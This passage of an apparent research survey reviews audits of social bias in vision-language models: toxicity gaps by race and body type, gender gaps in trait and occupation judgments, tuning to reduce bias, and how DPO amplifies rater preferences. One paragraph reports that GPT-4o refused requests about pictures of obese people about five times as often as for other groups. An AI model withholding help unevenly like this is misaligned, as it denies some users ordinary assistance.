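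Pictures of Black people and obese people drew the most toxic descriptions more often than chance would predict. Among the sets with the largest differences, pictures of Black people produced the highest toxicity score 40% to 50% of the time, although they made up only 2 of the 12 versions, or 17%. Pictures of obese people did so 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% if every version were equally likely. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may overrate the toxicity of text about some groups, but they found substantial agreement between its scores and human judgments. When they tested the models on a set of real photographs, the most toxic answers were again about Black people.

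GPT-4o had smaller toxicity differences than the open models, partly because it refused some requests. It declined the keyword prompt for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. A refusal contains no insult, so it lowers the toxicity score, but it also gives users less help with pictures of obese people. Refusals could also help explain the advantage of closed models that Fu and colleagues report.

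The results also depended on the type of question. When the researchers asked for numerical ratings of job performance or suitability, the models mostly rated groups alike. Body type was again the exception, as the models gave obese people lower ratings. A test based only on ratings would have missed most of the differences that appeared in the open-ended answers. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) later applied the counterfactual method to cultural bias.

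### Real photographs and 22 open models

Researchers can closely control generated pictures, but the pictures may contain stereotypes. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), Girrbach and colleagues instead used 5,000 real photographs, half of men and half of women. They asked 22 open models about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and women. None of the traits or skills can be judged from a photograph, so "unsure" is usually the appropriate answer.

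Since the photographs show different people, something other than gender could cause a gap. The researchers removed pictures in which another model recognised a job, but other differences may remain. If the women in the photographs smile more often than the men, for example, a model could call them friendlier because of their smiles rather than their gender.

Girrbach and colleagues counted a model as biased on a trait, skill or occupation if the gap between men and women was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They ranked models by the share of items with such a gap. This share measures how consistently a model distinguishes men from women, but not how large the gaps are. Because each image collection had 500 pictures of each gender, even a gap of about 0.02 would be significant if the probabilities typically lay 0.1 from their average.

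All but one of the models had significant gaps for more than 60% of the personality traits, and two reached 95%. The exception was MobileVLM-1.7B, a small model that followed the prompts less well than most of the others. Models tended to associate negative traits such as "arrogant" and "moody" with men, and positive ones such as "friendly" and "generous" with women, although they associated "wise" and "humble" with men. They associated most skills with women, but "lead" and "work under pressure" with men.

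The gaps for occupations largely followed the US labour market. Models linked carpenters and construction workers with men, and nurses and receptionists with women. In the InternVL2 and Bunny families, the ranking of occupations by gap correlated strongly with the share of those jobs held by women (above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). Cleaners were an exception, because the models associated the job with men, while women hold 88% of the US jobs that the researchers matched to it.

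More capable models did not have less occupational bias. Three InternVL2 models had significant gaps for more than 80% of occupations, while most LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models stayed below 40%. A stronger model may have learned the real distribution of jobs more accurately. That knowledge helps answer questions about employment statistics, but it can't justify a conclusion about whether a particular woman would be a good carpenter.

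### Language models before and after visual training

None of these results shows whether instruction tuning created the bias, reduced it or left it unchanged. That would require testing a model before and after that stage. Howard and colleagues come close by comparing each open model with the language model inside it. The language model can't receive a picture, so they gave it a sentence saying that it was looking at a picture of, for example, an obese male accountant, and asked for the same kind of keywords.

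The table gives the toxicity difference that the worst tenth of sets reached or exceeded. The figures for the language models are calculated from the multimodal models' published results and the published changes.

| Model | Race and gender, language model | Race and gender, multimodal | Physical and gender, language model | Physical and gender, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
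| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Much of the difference was therefore present before the models received any visual training, and in most cases it then grew, especially for physical characteristics. The two sets of scores were correlated for every model, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77.

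LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP both use the language model Vicuna-7B, so they started from the same values. On the physical and gender sets, the difference then grew by 0.13 for LLaVA but only 0.04 for InstructBLIP, which shows that the effect of visual training on bias varies. The two models differ in both connector and tuning data, so either could be responsible.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because it covers caption training as well. Text that explicitly calls someone obese may prompt more caution than a picture would. Zong and colleagues found that multimodal models answer more requests of every kind than the language models they are built on. If the same is true here, some of the increase could come from associations that the language model already had but did not express.

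Girrbach and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral-7B had significant gaps for 72% of occupations, whereas the two versions built on Vicuna were among the less biased models. All three use the same image encoder. The researchers consider the language model the likely reason for the difference, though they did not test the language models on their own.

### Why ordinary examples preserve the association

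Wang and colleagues suggest that social bias comes from unbalanced pre-training data, which would mean it arises before instruction tuning. Ordinary tuning would probably leave it in place.

The supervised loss can reward a model for using gender as a clue. Suppose the tuning data contains equal numbers of men and women in white coats, and nothing else in the pictures reveals their jobs. In the example answers, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are labeled nurses, and the rest are labeled doctors. A model that ignores gender does best by giving "nurse" a probability of 0.4 for everyone, and its average loss on the job word is about 0.67. A model that uses gender can give "nurse" a probability of 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men, which lowers the loss to about 0.59.

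Every answer in this example could be correct for the person shown, so removing factual errors from the data would not remove the bias. This makes the bias harder to fix than invented objects in example answers.

Ordinary data, such as everyday photographs or an unbalanced set of captions turned into conversations, also contains few pairs of examples that differ only in the person shown. If a training set included the same scene with a man and with a woman, and the same answer for both, a model that relied on gender would have a higher loss on that pair. The loss is computed separately for each picture and doesn't directly compare the answers about different people.

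Finally, examples that teach a model to decline personal judgments can hide an association without removing it. InternVL2-26B favoured "unsure" on 57% of Girrbach and colleagues' prompts, the highest share of any model. Even so, its probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women for more than 80% of occupations. Testing only its final answers would have missed many of these differences, which could still affect its response if a user rephrased the question or insisted on an answer.

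Instructions not to judge people by appearance raise the same problem, since they don't change the model's weights. Howard and colleagues tried five such instructions on the physical and gender sets. The most effective reduced the difference in the worst tenth of sets from 0.39 to 0.18 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. For LLaVA-Gemma, all five increased the difference.

These explanations fit the audits but are largely untested. Researchers could test them directly by tuning copies of one model on datasets that differ only in how strongly jobs correlate with gender, then comparing the gaps.

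### Tuning a model to reduce the gap

Researchers can also train against bias deliberately. Girrbach and colleagues tried this on five of their models, using questions about half of the traits, skills and occupations. For each picture, training lowered

loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|.

This pushes the model towards giving "yes" and "no" equal probabilities for everyone. The researchers then tested it on the other half of the traits, skills and occupations, with new wordings and pictures. The table gives averages over the five models. The bias columns show the share of items with a significant gap, and the last two columns show scores on general tests of image understanding, where higher is better.

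| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | 0.60 | 1,774 |
| Instruction not to judge by appearance | 80% | 40% | 41% | 0.53 | 1,728 |
| Tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 56% | 22% | 38% | 0.54 | 1,532 |
| Tuning all of the language model's layers | 38% | 18% | 29% | 0.45 | 1,470 |
| Tuning only a learned prefix to the prompt | 14% | 2% | 15% | 0.24 | 762 |

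Tuning clearly narrowed the measured gaps, including on traits and occupations absent from the training data. But the methods that reduced bias most also damaged general ability most. The learned prefix nearly eliminated significant gaps for skills but cut both general scores by more than half. The researchers recommend one of the two direct tuning methods as the best compromise. They also tried removing parts of the network that seemed important for bias, but removing just 10% lowered the MMBench score to 0.38.

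The effect of tuning varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In InternVL2-8B, tuning halved the share of biased traits and removed almost all significant gaps for skills and occupations. Tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had started with the least of the five models. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the method may be too aggressive for a model with little bias.

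It is also unclear what the models learned, because the loss never compares men with women, and a model can satisfy it by favouring no answer for anyone. The loss doesn't reward "unsure" either, although that would usually be the right answer. In the examples shown, the tuned model spread its probability more evenly over all three options. The researchers suspect this happened because the training shuffled the order of the options, which taught the model to treat the letters A, B and C alike.

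If the tuned models simply spread probability across the answer letters, the gap would shrink without showing that they had become less biased, just as it would if they refused every question. This habit could also explain some of the lost ability, because MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The evaluation did not measure whether the tuned models wrote less stereotyped stories or descriptions, so the improvement may be limited to questions with fixed options.

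Still, the experiment shows that developers can narrow measured gaps without having anyone rank answers. They could aim for the same target with ordinary supervised examples. If half of the example answers were "yes" and half "no", regardless of the person's gender, the supervised loss would be lowest when the model gave each a probability of 0.5. Counterfactual pairs with identical, informative answers might work better, since they would discourage the model from using gender without rewarding indecision. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) instead intervenes while a finished model is generating text.

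### Preference training and the raters' own bias

Preference training could reduce bias if raters notice stereotyped answers and reject them in favour of neutral ones. Stereotypes are hard to notice in ordinary preference pairs, because both answers are about the same picture.

Raters may also share the stereotype. Suppose they compare "nurse" and "doctor" for many pictures of women in white coats and choose "nurse" 60% of the time. With supervised tuning on examples in the same proportion, the loss is lowest when the model says "nurse" 60% of the time. DPO can go much further. Its loss is lowest when

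change in the odds of "nurse" against "doctor" = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would answer "nurse" about 98% of the time. Training usually stops before this point, and other examples affect the model's answers in other ways. But DPO can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. It would amplify a preference for neutral answers just as much, so the outcome depends on what raters prefer.

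The available measurements don't show which effect is more common. Girrbach and colleagues audited the LLaVA-RLHF models of Sun and colleagues and found conflicting results. LLaVA-RLHF-7B had significant gaps for only 10% of skills, the lowest share of all 22 models, while LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest, at 95%. For occupations, however, LLaVA-RLHF-13B had gaps for 53%, compared with less than 40% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

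These models differ in their supervised data as well as their preference training, and the 7B versions also use different image encoders. LLaVA-RLHF-7B was also less accurate at recognising occupations (77%, compared with about 95% for most models), so its low score for skills may partly reflect poorer understanding. The audit did not include LLaVA-SFT+, the version just before RLHF, which would have been a much better comparison. Sun and colleagues also did not instruct their raters to look for social bias.

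Luo and colleagues report that most audio models inherit their safety training from a language model that went through RLHF on text. If that applies to the models in the fairness studies, preference training on text did not prevent them from responding to the age or gender of a voice. The survey recommends that developers collect preferences about audio itself, mainly to stop harmful requests that rely on tone or other features of speech. Reducing social bias would also require raters to hear the same words in different voices and judge whether the answers should differ.
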